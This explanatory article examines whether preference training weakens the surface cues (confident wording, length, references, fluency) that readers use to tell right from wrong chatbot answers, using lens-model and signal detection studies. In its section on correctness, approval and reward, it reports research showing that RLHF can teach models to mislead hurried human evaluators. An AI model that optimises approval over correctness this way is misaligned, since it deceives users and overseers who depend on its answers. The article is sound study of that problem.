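# Does preference training destroy the surface cues people use to spot wrong answers?

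## What are surface cues and preference training, and how does the lens model connect them?

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to produce answers people prefer. It takes place after the model has learned to predict text. A surface cue is a feature of an answer that a reader can notice without checking the content, such as fluent prose, confident wording, length or detail. Readers who cannot check an answer have little else to judge it by. If preference training makes wrong answers as polished as right ones, polish no longer helps those readers tell them apart. To find out whether this happens, we need to know which cues readers use, whether those cues correlate with correctness, and whether training changes either. Psychologists have had a framework for such questions, the lens model, since the mid-twentieth century.

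Suppose someone asks a model twice when the Suez Canal opened. The first time, the model answers that the canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction under Ferdinand de Lesseps. The second time, it answers that the canal opened in November 1871, after twelve years of construction under Ferdinand de Lesseps. The first answer is right, but nothing in the wording of the second shows that it is wrong. The second answer is as long as the first, names a month, does not hedge, and gives a construction time that fits its opening date, since digging began in 1859. A reader who doesn't know the date can look it up or rely on cues in the writing, but here those cues don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

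Over thousands of answers, the wrong ones might be vaguer, shorter, or more hesitant often enough to help an attentive reader spot them, though a single pair of answers is little evidence of such a pattern.

### How preference training works

Most accounts of preference training start with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, called labelers, to write example answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't involve comparing answers.

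Next, labelers read and ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that researchers build a reward model by removing the supervised model's final layer and training the rest to return a single number for a prompt and an answer. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, gives the chance that a person prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when d is 1, and 88% when d is 2. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible.

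People take no part in the last step. The model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its supervised version, because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers and its scores are less reliable on text unlike anything the labelers read. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

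Preference training raised approval so much that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say this approval came mostly from their labelers and the researchers themselves.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes it as refining the model through a loss function built on the same Bradley–Terry formula. For each recorded pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO, unlike PPO, doesn't need new answers during training. DPO still relies on human comparisons, so if labelers preferred longer or more confident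 answers, the data contain that preference under either method.

When a task has an answer key or a set of tests, training can use a program instead of people's opinions to check the model's result and set the reward. Fluency and confidence then earn no reward by themselves, so the 1871 answer would have scored zero despite mentioning de Lesseps. But much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, and a program that checks only the final result doesn't score the explanation around it.

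### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that the word "reward" tends to blur. Correctness is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive at scale. Human approval is the verdict of ordinary evaluators, who are short of time and take shortcuts. The training reward is an automatic proxy for that approval, usually the output of a reward model. PPO directly raises only the training reward. Approval rises with it if the proxy is good, and correctness rises too if the evaluators are also hard to fool.

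In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. In a pilot study, human evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program before giving a verdict. To match this, the researchers rewarded programs during training for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human approval at 0.59, nearly as well as one evaluator's verdict correlated with another's (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49). An automatic check therefore doesn't guarantee correctness by itself, since this one was about as easy to satisfy as a hurried evaluator.

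All three quantities can rise together. On tasks where an answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of cases versus 41%). Preference training may therefore make answers both better and smoother, which is partly why nobody can determine its effect on surface cues by reasoning alone.

### The lens model

In the 1930s, while many of his colleagues studied optical illusions, Egon Brunswik studied how people perceive things in ordinary surroundings. People can't perceive an object's size or distance directly, so they infer it from cues such as the image on the retina, each of which is fallible. According to *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, the picture of a lens came from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, and Brunswik added experiment and measurement. In the picture, lines spread out from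 the hidden fact to the cues, then converge from the cues on a person's judgement.

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgement. He had ten clinical psychologists estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Researchers have since applied the same design to fields including weather forecasting, accounting and teaching. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) uses a medical study as its illustration, in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would live.

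When the lens model is applied to chatbots, the hidden fact is whether an answer is correct, the cues are the answer's visible features, and the judgement is whether the reader thinks it is correct. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is associated with actual correctness, and cue utilization is how strongly the same cue is associated with the reader's judgement. Achievement is the correlation between readers' judgements and actual correctness. Validity is a property of the answers, so a developer can change it while utilization, a property of the readers, stays the same.

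When a reader relies on a single cue, achievement is the product of the cue's validity (its correlation with correctness) and its correlation with acceptance. If length correlates 0.1 with correctness and 0.6 with acceptance, achievement is 0.06, hardly better than guessing. If the validity of length were 0.5, the same reader would reach 0.30.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied lens-model ideas to chatbot answers, relating features such as length and formatting to the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses. This covers the readers' half of the lens, but the other half relates those features to the truth, which requires a record of which answers were true. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that researchers can only infer how people use cues from the judgements they make. It applies the lens model to language models acting as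 judges, where researchers can also inspect how the cues are represented internally.

### The lens model equation

Real answers offer several cues at once, and the cues overlap: long answers also tend to be detailed ones. The standard treatment, from a 1964 paper by L. R. Tucker, fits two linear models to the same set of cues. One predicts correctness and the other predicts the reader's judgement. Achievement then breaks down as

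r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

where

- r_a is achievement;
- R_e is the multiple correlation between the cues and correctness, that is, how well the best linear combination of cues predicts whether an answer is right (the e stands for environment);
- R_s is the same quantity for the reader's judgements, and measures how consistently the reader follows one linear rule (the s stands for subject);
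- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two models, and is high when the reader weights the cues much as the facts warrant;
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two models, the parts of correctness and of judgement that the linear models leave over.

The equation follows from algebra and requires no theory of the mind. When correctness and the reader's judgement are both scaled to have variance 1, correctness splits into a predicted part, with standard deviation R_e, and an error, with standard deviation √(1−R_e²). The reader's judgement splits the same way. In a least-squares fit, errors are uncorrelated with every cue. Both models use the same cues, so the predicted part of each is uncorrelated with the error of the other. The correlation between correctness and judgement therefore has only two terms, one from the two predicted parts and one from the two errors.

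If R_e = 0.5, G = 0.9, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0, achievement is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. This reader weights the cues well and applies the weights fairly consistently, so achievement is low mainly because of R_e. Perfect weighting and consistency would raise it only to 0.5. R_e is the highest achievement any reader can reach without knowledge from beyond the cues, as long as the linear model captures the information in the cues. If training lowered R_e to 0.2, this reader's achievement would fall to about 0.14, even with the same weighting and consistency.

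C captures the effect of outside knowledge. For example, a reader may remember that the canal opened in 1869, but a researcher who has coded only length, confidence and detail has no variable for that. With C = 0.2 in the example, the second term adds about 0.10 and achievement rises to 0.46. C also captures any cue the researcher forgot to code and any cue with a non-linear effect, such as detail that helps up to a point and then becomes suspicious.

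Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled about five decades of lens studies. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the published version, covers 249 task environments from 86 papers and reports "fairly high levels" of achievement on average. In their 2007 working paper of the same title, which used a slightly different collection of 259 environments from 78 papers, mean achievement was 0.55, and the other means were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C.

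These figures are probably too high for someone reading chatbot answers. In most of the environments, participants could learn over blocks of trials. Mean achievement was 0.60 with learning and 0.44 without it, and G was 0.85 with learning and 0.70 without it. G was also lower in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88). A chatbot answer contains many cues, and its reader seldom finds out whether it was right. The mean R_e of 0.79 describes the tasks experimenters chose, many of them artificial, so it is not an estimate of how well the surface cues in an AI answer predict its correctness.

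In the working paper, R_e was practically uncorrelated with G (−0.01) and R_s (0.08) across all environments, so people weighted the cues about as well, and used them about as consistently, in unpredictable settings as in predictable ones. In field studies alone, however, judges were less consistent where the environment was less predictable (a correlation of 0.52). If a model's cues lost validity, its readers might therefore also use them less consistently, though this extrapolates from tasks quite unlike reading a chatbot.

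Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann object that earlier meta-analyses averaged results without correcting for measurement error and similar artifacts, and found that correcting for them raises the components. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object to the method's fixed weights. People swap one cue for another from case to case and adjust with experience, and a single set of weights averages out these changes. They also cite experiments in which people new to a task first use the cues that stand out most, regardless of how valid those cues are. This habit is worrying when people read text that a developer has tuned to please them.

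### Sensitivity, criterion and the false positive rate

Achievement is a single number, so it doesn't distinguish the different ways a reader can go wrong when accepting or rejecting an answer. Signal detection theory, also from psychology, separates a reader's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from their criterion, which is their general readiness to say "right". (Lens-model researchers use "criterion" for the hidden fact itself.) The next example has three imaginary readers who each judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

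| Reader | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| Ben | 90 | 10 | 57 | 43 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Clara | 66 | 34 | 57 | 43 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a reader accepts as right. It is 40% for Anna and 57% for both Ben and Clara. Ben can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as Anna can, but he says yes more easily, so he accepts more of both. Clara says yes about as often as Anna overall, but she can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. d′ is a measure of how well a reader can tell them apart. To calculate it, we convert the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted into positions on a standard normal curve, then subtract the second from the first. For Anna, d′ is 0.84 −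 (−0.25), or about 1.1.

The false positive rate alone cannot distinguish Ben from Clara, so a study also has to report how people judged right answers. Preference training that made every answer look a little better could make Anna judge like Ben, whereas training that made wrong answers look like right ones would make her judge like Clara. *Represented but misread* makes the same distinction for language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A bias toward answering "human" shifts the criterion equally for all texts and does not change the evidence.

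### Likelihood ratios and calibration

Suppose Anna accepts confident-sounding answers and rejects the rest. Her row in the table then also shows that confident wording appears in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how many times more often it appears in right answers than in wrong ones, here 2. If 70% of the model's answers are right, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3 before Anna reads it. Confident wording doubles the odds to 14 to 3, or an 82% chance of being right. Hesitant wording appears in 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of one third, and lowers the chance to 44%. If the model instead sounded confident in 90% of both right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 1, and the chance would stay at 70% whether an answer sounded confident or hesitant.

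Some models also state their confidence as a number. Calibration is how closely that number matches the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. If a model gives 200 answers at "90% sure" and 180 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. A calibrated model's confidence may still not help a reader spot errors. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't use that figure to tell which answers to doubt. Conversely, a model that attaches "99%" to most of its right answers and "90%" to most of its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a reader who has learned the pattern can catch many of its mistakes.

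## Which surface cues do readers rely on when they judge a model's answer?

There is good evidence that readers reward confident wording and length, and weaker evidence that they reward references, quotations and complex language. Researchers can measure cue utilization with only a set of answers and people's judgements of them. Some change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and see whether judgements change, which can show that the cue sways readers. Others search a large collection of judgements for features that go with high ratings. This covers many more answers, but it can't settle whether people like long answers for their length or for something else that long answers tend to have.

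### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded by adding instructions to the prompts that were hidden from the readers. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, simple language or complex language.

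One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The first group was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The authors marked about 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers in which each group marked a factual error.

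| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers undercounted factual errors under every instruction, most of all in assertive answers, where they marked about one for every eleven the authors found. In cautious answers, they marked more than one for every two. The crowdworkers did not necessarily mark the same answers as the authors, so these ratios do not show what share of the errors they caught. Crowdworkers marked more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a hidden instruction, while the authors found fewer.

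Readers therefore took assertiveness as a sign of accuracy, although the more assertive answers in this set had, if anything, more errors. That link between assertiveness and errors is uncertain. The 300 answers were spread over five conditions, about 60 in each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is fewer than ten answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. And a hidden instruction set the tone, so the experiment can't show whether a model without such an instruction sounds more assertive when it is right.

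Crowdworkers marked errors at similar rates in simple and complex language (5.1% and 4.4%), although the authors found fewer errors in the complex answers. If the difference the authors found is real, readers ignored a somewhat valid cue, but that difference is only about four answers.

Rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since a good answer may seem more assertive because it is good. These overall ratings matter because they resemble the judgments that preference training learns from.

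*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested confident wording more directly. In its two main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the exam questions unaided, so they had to judge those answers largely by the explanation.

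In the second experiment, with 179 of these people, the models presented each answer in nine styles. Each style combined a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each question appeared in every style about equally often across participants, so the wording carried no information about whether the answer was right. Participants' estimates still rose with each step up in expressed confidence, for all three models.

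That is strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show that readers are foolish. A reader who hears "I am not sure" has good reason to think the answer is less likely to be right when nothing suggests that the researchers chose the phrase. Such an explicit statement is also a more obvious cue than the assertive tone in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

Hedging seems to prompt scrutiny outside the laboratory too. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. They used a language model to classify each message as accepting the answer, checking it (by asking for a source, for example) or challenging it. Among messages that responded to a checkable claim, 28.7% checked or challenged it. Users did both more often when the answer was worded uncertainly, with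 a slight tilt towards checking. However, models may hedge more on hard questions, where users would have doubts anyway. Some users counted as accepting an answer may also have looked it up elsewhere, since the label means only that they carried on without visible objection.

### How well readers judge ordinary explanations

In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people the models' ordinary explanations. They compared people's confidence in the answers with each model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. They measured both calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. For example, if people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 0.30. AUC, the measure of discrimination,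 is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two calibration errors the calibration gap. It was wide for the exam questions, where participants mostly overestimated the models, and narrow for the trivia questions. The discrimination gap, the difference between the two AUCs, was similar for all three models. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information to readers.

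The choice of questions affected the calibration figures. The researchers picked more hard questions than a random sample would contain, in order to cover all levels of model confidence. The small GPT-4o got 85% of a 5,000-question sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who knew roughly how accurate the model usually was would have looked overconfident. This affects the discrimination gap less, because the model and its readers were scored on the same questions and AUC doesn't depend on the general level of confidence.

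Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalysed the judgements of the 179 people who had seen all the styles, keeping only those in which the style happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was at most 65% and "sure" explanations where it was above 75%. In the selected judgements, readers' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, and calibration error fell to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.11 respectively.

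The readers in this simulation had learned nothing new, since the researchers only selected among judgements already made. Selection made expressed confidence somewhat predictive of correctness, which it had not been before, so the same reading habits produced better judgements. The figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

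Matched wording helped participants notice when an answer was doubtful, but it did not improve their own choices, because they didn't know enough to find the right answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

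### Length and detail

The same experiment isolates the effect of length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and its bare statements of confidence about 9. People trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least. Yet their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, which the statistical analysis treats as moderate evidence of no effect. Length therefore made readers more willing to trust an answer without making them better at judging whether it was right.

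PRISM, a collection of ratings from late 2023 that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, is the best source on how people react to a wider range of answers. Participants talked to chatbots about their values, a controversial subject or a topic of their choice. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message, adjusting for the model and the order in which the answers appeared. The table shows the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

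| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with people's ratings, but it explained only a modest part of them. The best and worst ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, and all twelve features together raised the share of variation explained from 19.5% to 25.6%. The figure for length dropped from 5.56 points to 1.84 in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, so some of the original figure may reflect other differences between models' answers. People also differed in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was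 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, so some participants hardly rewarded it at all.

People may prefer longer answers just because they are more useful, without believing they are more accurate. PRISM offers some evidence on this because participants also rated how "factual and informative" their chosen answer was. They seem to have responded to the amount of text. Their ratings rose with the answer's length relative to the alternatives (a standardized association of 0.09). The density of numbers and names, which might be expected to make an answer look well researched, had almost no association with the ratings (0.01).

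However, the survey item combines accuracy and informativeness, and a longer answer can be more informative without seeming more accurate. PRISM also doesn't record which answers were correct, so it can't show whether rewarding length was a mistake.

Readers do not always judge longer answers more favorably. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem, and that crowdworkers marked more factual errors in both very short and very long answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged wrong answers most accurately when the answers were of medium length, with an estimated 54% chance of judging them correctly, compared with 25% for short answers and 31% for long ones.

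*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared brief and extensive displays of an AI's reasoning. When participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, they agreed with it 77.3% of the time with no reasoning shown, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Showing reasoning raised agreement, but making it longer added very little. Steyvers and colleagues, however, found a difference between short and long explanations, so the effect of length probably depends on the task and on how much text readers see at the start.

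### References and quotations

References can serve as a surface cue for readers who never check them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), three evaluators from the research team assessed answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's LeChat over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts assessed the same answers and then examined the evaluators' scores and comments. The evaluators tended to reward answers for being dense and having many references, whether or not the references were relevant or even existed.

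For example, when asked about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386. The analysts thought the length and many references of Gemini's answer gave it an "illusion of validity", which the evaluators did not always criticize. When asked about an AI and Democracy Summit that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible pages on related topics, none of which mentioned the summit. The study had only three evaluators and 23 questions, so it can illustrate how references mislead but can't estimate how often.

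Larger collections of votes show a similar pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses people's choices between answers to research questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of an answer's citations was associated with a win rate 1.78 percentage points higher in the SciArena dataset (95% interval 0.06 to 3.51) and 11.65 points higher in the ResearchQA dataset (5.31 to 17.99). Both estimates are uncertain. A preference for varied citations could be reasonable, because a researcher may want the references themselves.

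In everyday conversations, chatbots often refer to sources without providing them. Biswas and Lin found language appealing to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers they analysed, and a written-out web address in 1.33%. Users checked and challenged answers containing such appeals more often, perhaps because they wanted to see the unnamed research, or because models use such language on disputed topics. This fits poorly with the idea that any show of authority makes readers less critical, although a user's follow-up question and an evaluator's score measure different reactions.

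Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured how cues in the same explanations related to both the correctness of the answer and people's reliance on it. Their 23 participants were experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before settling on a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt a suggestion.

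Coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question predicted that a suggestion was correct, but surface similarity and the presence of quotations predicted players' trust. A reader can spot a quotation at a glance but has to follow an argument to judge whether it is coherent, so the players' cues were easier to use. They still had some value, since explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The sample is small, and quiz experts have more knowledge to draw on than most people who consult a chatbot.

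### Impressions of the whole answer

Several findings suggest that readers form an overall impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of its accuracy, rather than weighing each cue separately. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920.

While running an attention check, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked off-topic answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. The check sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers lost marks for relevance, as they should have. They should not have lost marks for factual accuracy or self-contradiction, because the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the prompt, and being off topic does not make an answer contradict itself.

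The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study also confused correctness with depth or with being up to date, and sometimes gave a high score alongside a critical comment. The analysts concluded that a general feeling about the answer drove the scores. On a question about planning a journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance because it contained no actual train schedule. Another made the same complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

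If readers judge by general impression, a single factual error may lower their opinion of an otherwise pleasing answer only slightly. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take effort to find, while a refusal is obvious. Crowdworkers agreed with one another far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

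The cues readers use depend partly on the task, though. When crowdworkers had to look for specific errors before rating quality, their ratings tracked almost every type of error more closely.

Readers are also influenced by whether an answer matches their own opinion. In the quiz tournaments, when a team started with a wrong answer and one of its two AI systems repeated it while the other offered the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

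### Do readers know which cues they use?

Psychologists test whether people know which cues they rely on by comparing the weights people say they give to each cue with the weights a statistical model recovers from their judgements. Chen and colleagues note that the two usually match only partly. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements and fill in the rest with plausible theories. The resulting explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be right, but fail when the real influence is not obvious, as may be the case with word count, which few people would give as a reason for believing something.

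Before their conversations, PRISM participants said how much various qualities mattered to them. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. Chen and colleagues paired each of seven qualities with a feature that software can measure, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority showed no clear tendency to give its paired feature more weight in their ratings (the extra weight was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08).

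The mismatch may come from the measures rather than from poor self-knowledge, since the density of numbers and names had little to do with how factual an answer seemed. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, stated priorities did match behaviour, and people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it. Participants seem to have known which qualities they wanted in an answer, but this result doesn't show whether they knew which features gave them the impression of those qualities.

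People's explanations of particular choices fit this reading. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings were closely associated with how strongly they thought the chosen answer showed that quality (a standardized association of 0.55), but barely associated with its length relative to the alternatives (0.03). Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be reporting a real impression without knowing that length contributed to it. However, participants reported their perceptions and reasons at the same time, which could have made the two agree more.

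Participants had some insight into how much weight they gave length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback also gave length less weight in their other conversations. A one-standard-deviation shift towards such requests reduced the weight by 0.78 points, compared with an average weight of 5.56. The link held when Chen and colleagues used only feedback written before the ratings in question. But the feedback described how long participants like answers to be. Nobody asked them whether they take length as a sign of accuracy, and a person could report their preferred length honestly while being quite wrong about whether they do this.

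People who thought they knew more about a subject also didn't judge the models noticeably better. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each exam topic and compared those who expected to get more than half the questions right with the rest. For GPT-3.5's explanations, AUC was 0.600 in the more confident group and 0.579 in the other, a difference too small to count as evidence. The results for PaLM 2 were similar. The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study were researchers in communication technology who knew the purpose of the experiment. None of them objected when Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed related changes as if they answered the question.

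## Are fluency, confidence and detail good guides to truth when people write and speak?

Preference training can only destroy a cue that once worked. People learned to use fluency, confidence and detail to judge each other before chatbots existed, and these cues vary in reliability. A witness's confidence can be a very good guide to accuracy under the right conditions. How useful fluency is depends on how often the statements people encounter are true, and detail is a weak guide at best.

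### Fluency and the truth effect

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a statement feels to take in. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, participants rated the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". In a later session they rated a set of forty, half of them repeats, and gave the repeats higher truth ratings than the new statements. Many laboratories have replicated this result, which is called the truth effect.

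People are also more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read, even without repetition. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out strongly or moderately from the background. People more often judged the easier-to-read ones true. Other researchers found that people are more likely to believe an aphorism if it rhymes.

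Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it is reasonable to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Repetition makes statements fluent, so if most of the statements a person meets are true, most fluent statements are true. In their example, 90 of 100 familiar statements are true and a person accepts 60% of them, about the rate in one experiment with students. That person accepts 54 true statements and rejects 4 false ones, so 58% of the judgements are right, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

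But fluency doesn't help the person in that example tell true statements from false ones. They accept 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, so their sensitivity is zero, and someone who said "true" at random six times in ten would do equally well. An assumption of the argument is that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, so fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 among familiar statements.

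Fluency is more useful for comparing familiar statements with unfamiliar ones. Reber and Unkelbach point out that the Great Pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any particular false one. A reviewer of their paper gave an example in which one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and a person has met a third of the true statements but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. The person is then about 333 times as likely to have met a given true statement as a given false one (the likelihood ratio). Familiarity raises a statement's chance of being true from 0.1% to 25%, though it is still more likely to be false.

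Nobody has measured the mix of true and false statements that people meet in ordinary life. Reber and Unkelbach instead rely partly on the fact that speakers usually say what they believe, and partly on studies of reference works, one of which found error rates under 2% in both Wikipedia and a professional cancer database.

People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements whose truth they knew, such as "A day has 24 h." He used colour contrast to make all the true statements easy to read and all the false ones hard for one group, and did the reverse for another. When participants then judged unfamiliar statements, the first group favoured the easy ones as usual, while the second more often judged the hard ones true. The second group also became suspicious of repeated statements, although its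 training had involved only colour contrast. Later experiments did not find this transfer to repetition, and found the link between repetition and truth harder to reverse. Unkelbach concluded that people normally trust fluency because experience has taught them that it goes with truth.

This argument concerns claims that are easy to read because the reader has met them before. It doesn't show that smooth writing is a sign of truth, because a good writer can make a new and false claim just as easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach note that people seem unable to tell the different sources of ease apart, so they may trust a polished sentence as if they had met its claim before.

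### Confidence

Listeners have two good reasons to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. People usually feel surer of things they know, and people who sound sure but turn out to be wrong lose credibility. Psychologists call this inference the confidence heuristic.

The penalty deters bluffing only if listeners discover enough errors. Suppose a speaker gains one unit of credibility when listeners accept a confident claim, loses three when they discover that it is wrong, and gains nothing by hedging. If listeners discover every error, the speaker benefits from sounding confident only when the claim is more than 75% likely to be right. If they discover one error in ten, even a claim that is certainly wrong gains the speaker 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 units on average, so the speaker benefits from sounding confident about everything. With these numbers, the penalty doesn't deter bluffing at all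 when listeners discover fewer than one error in four.

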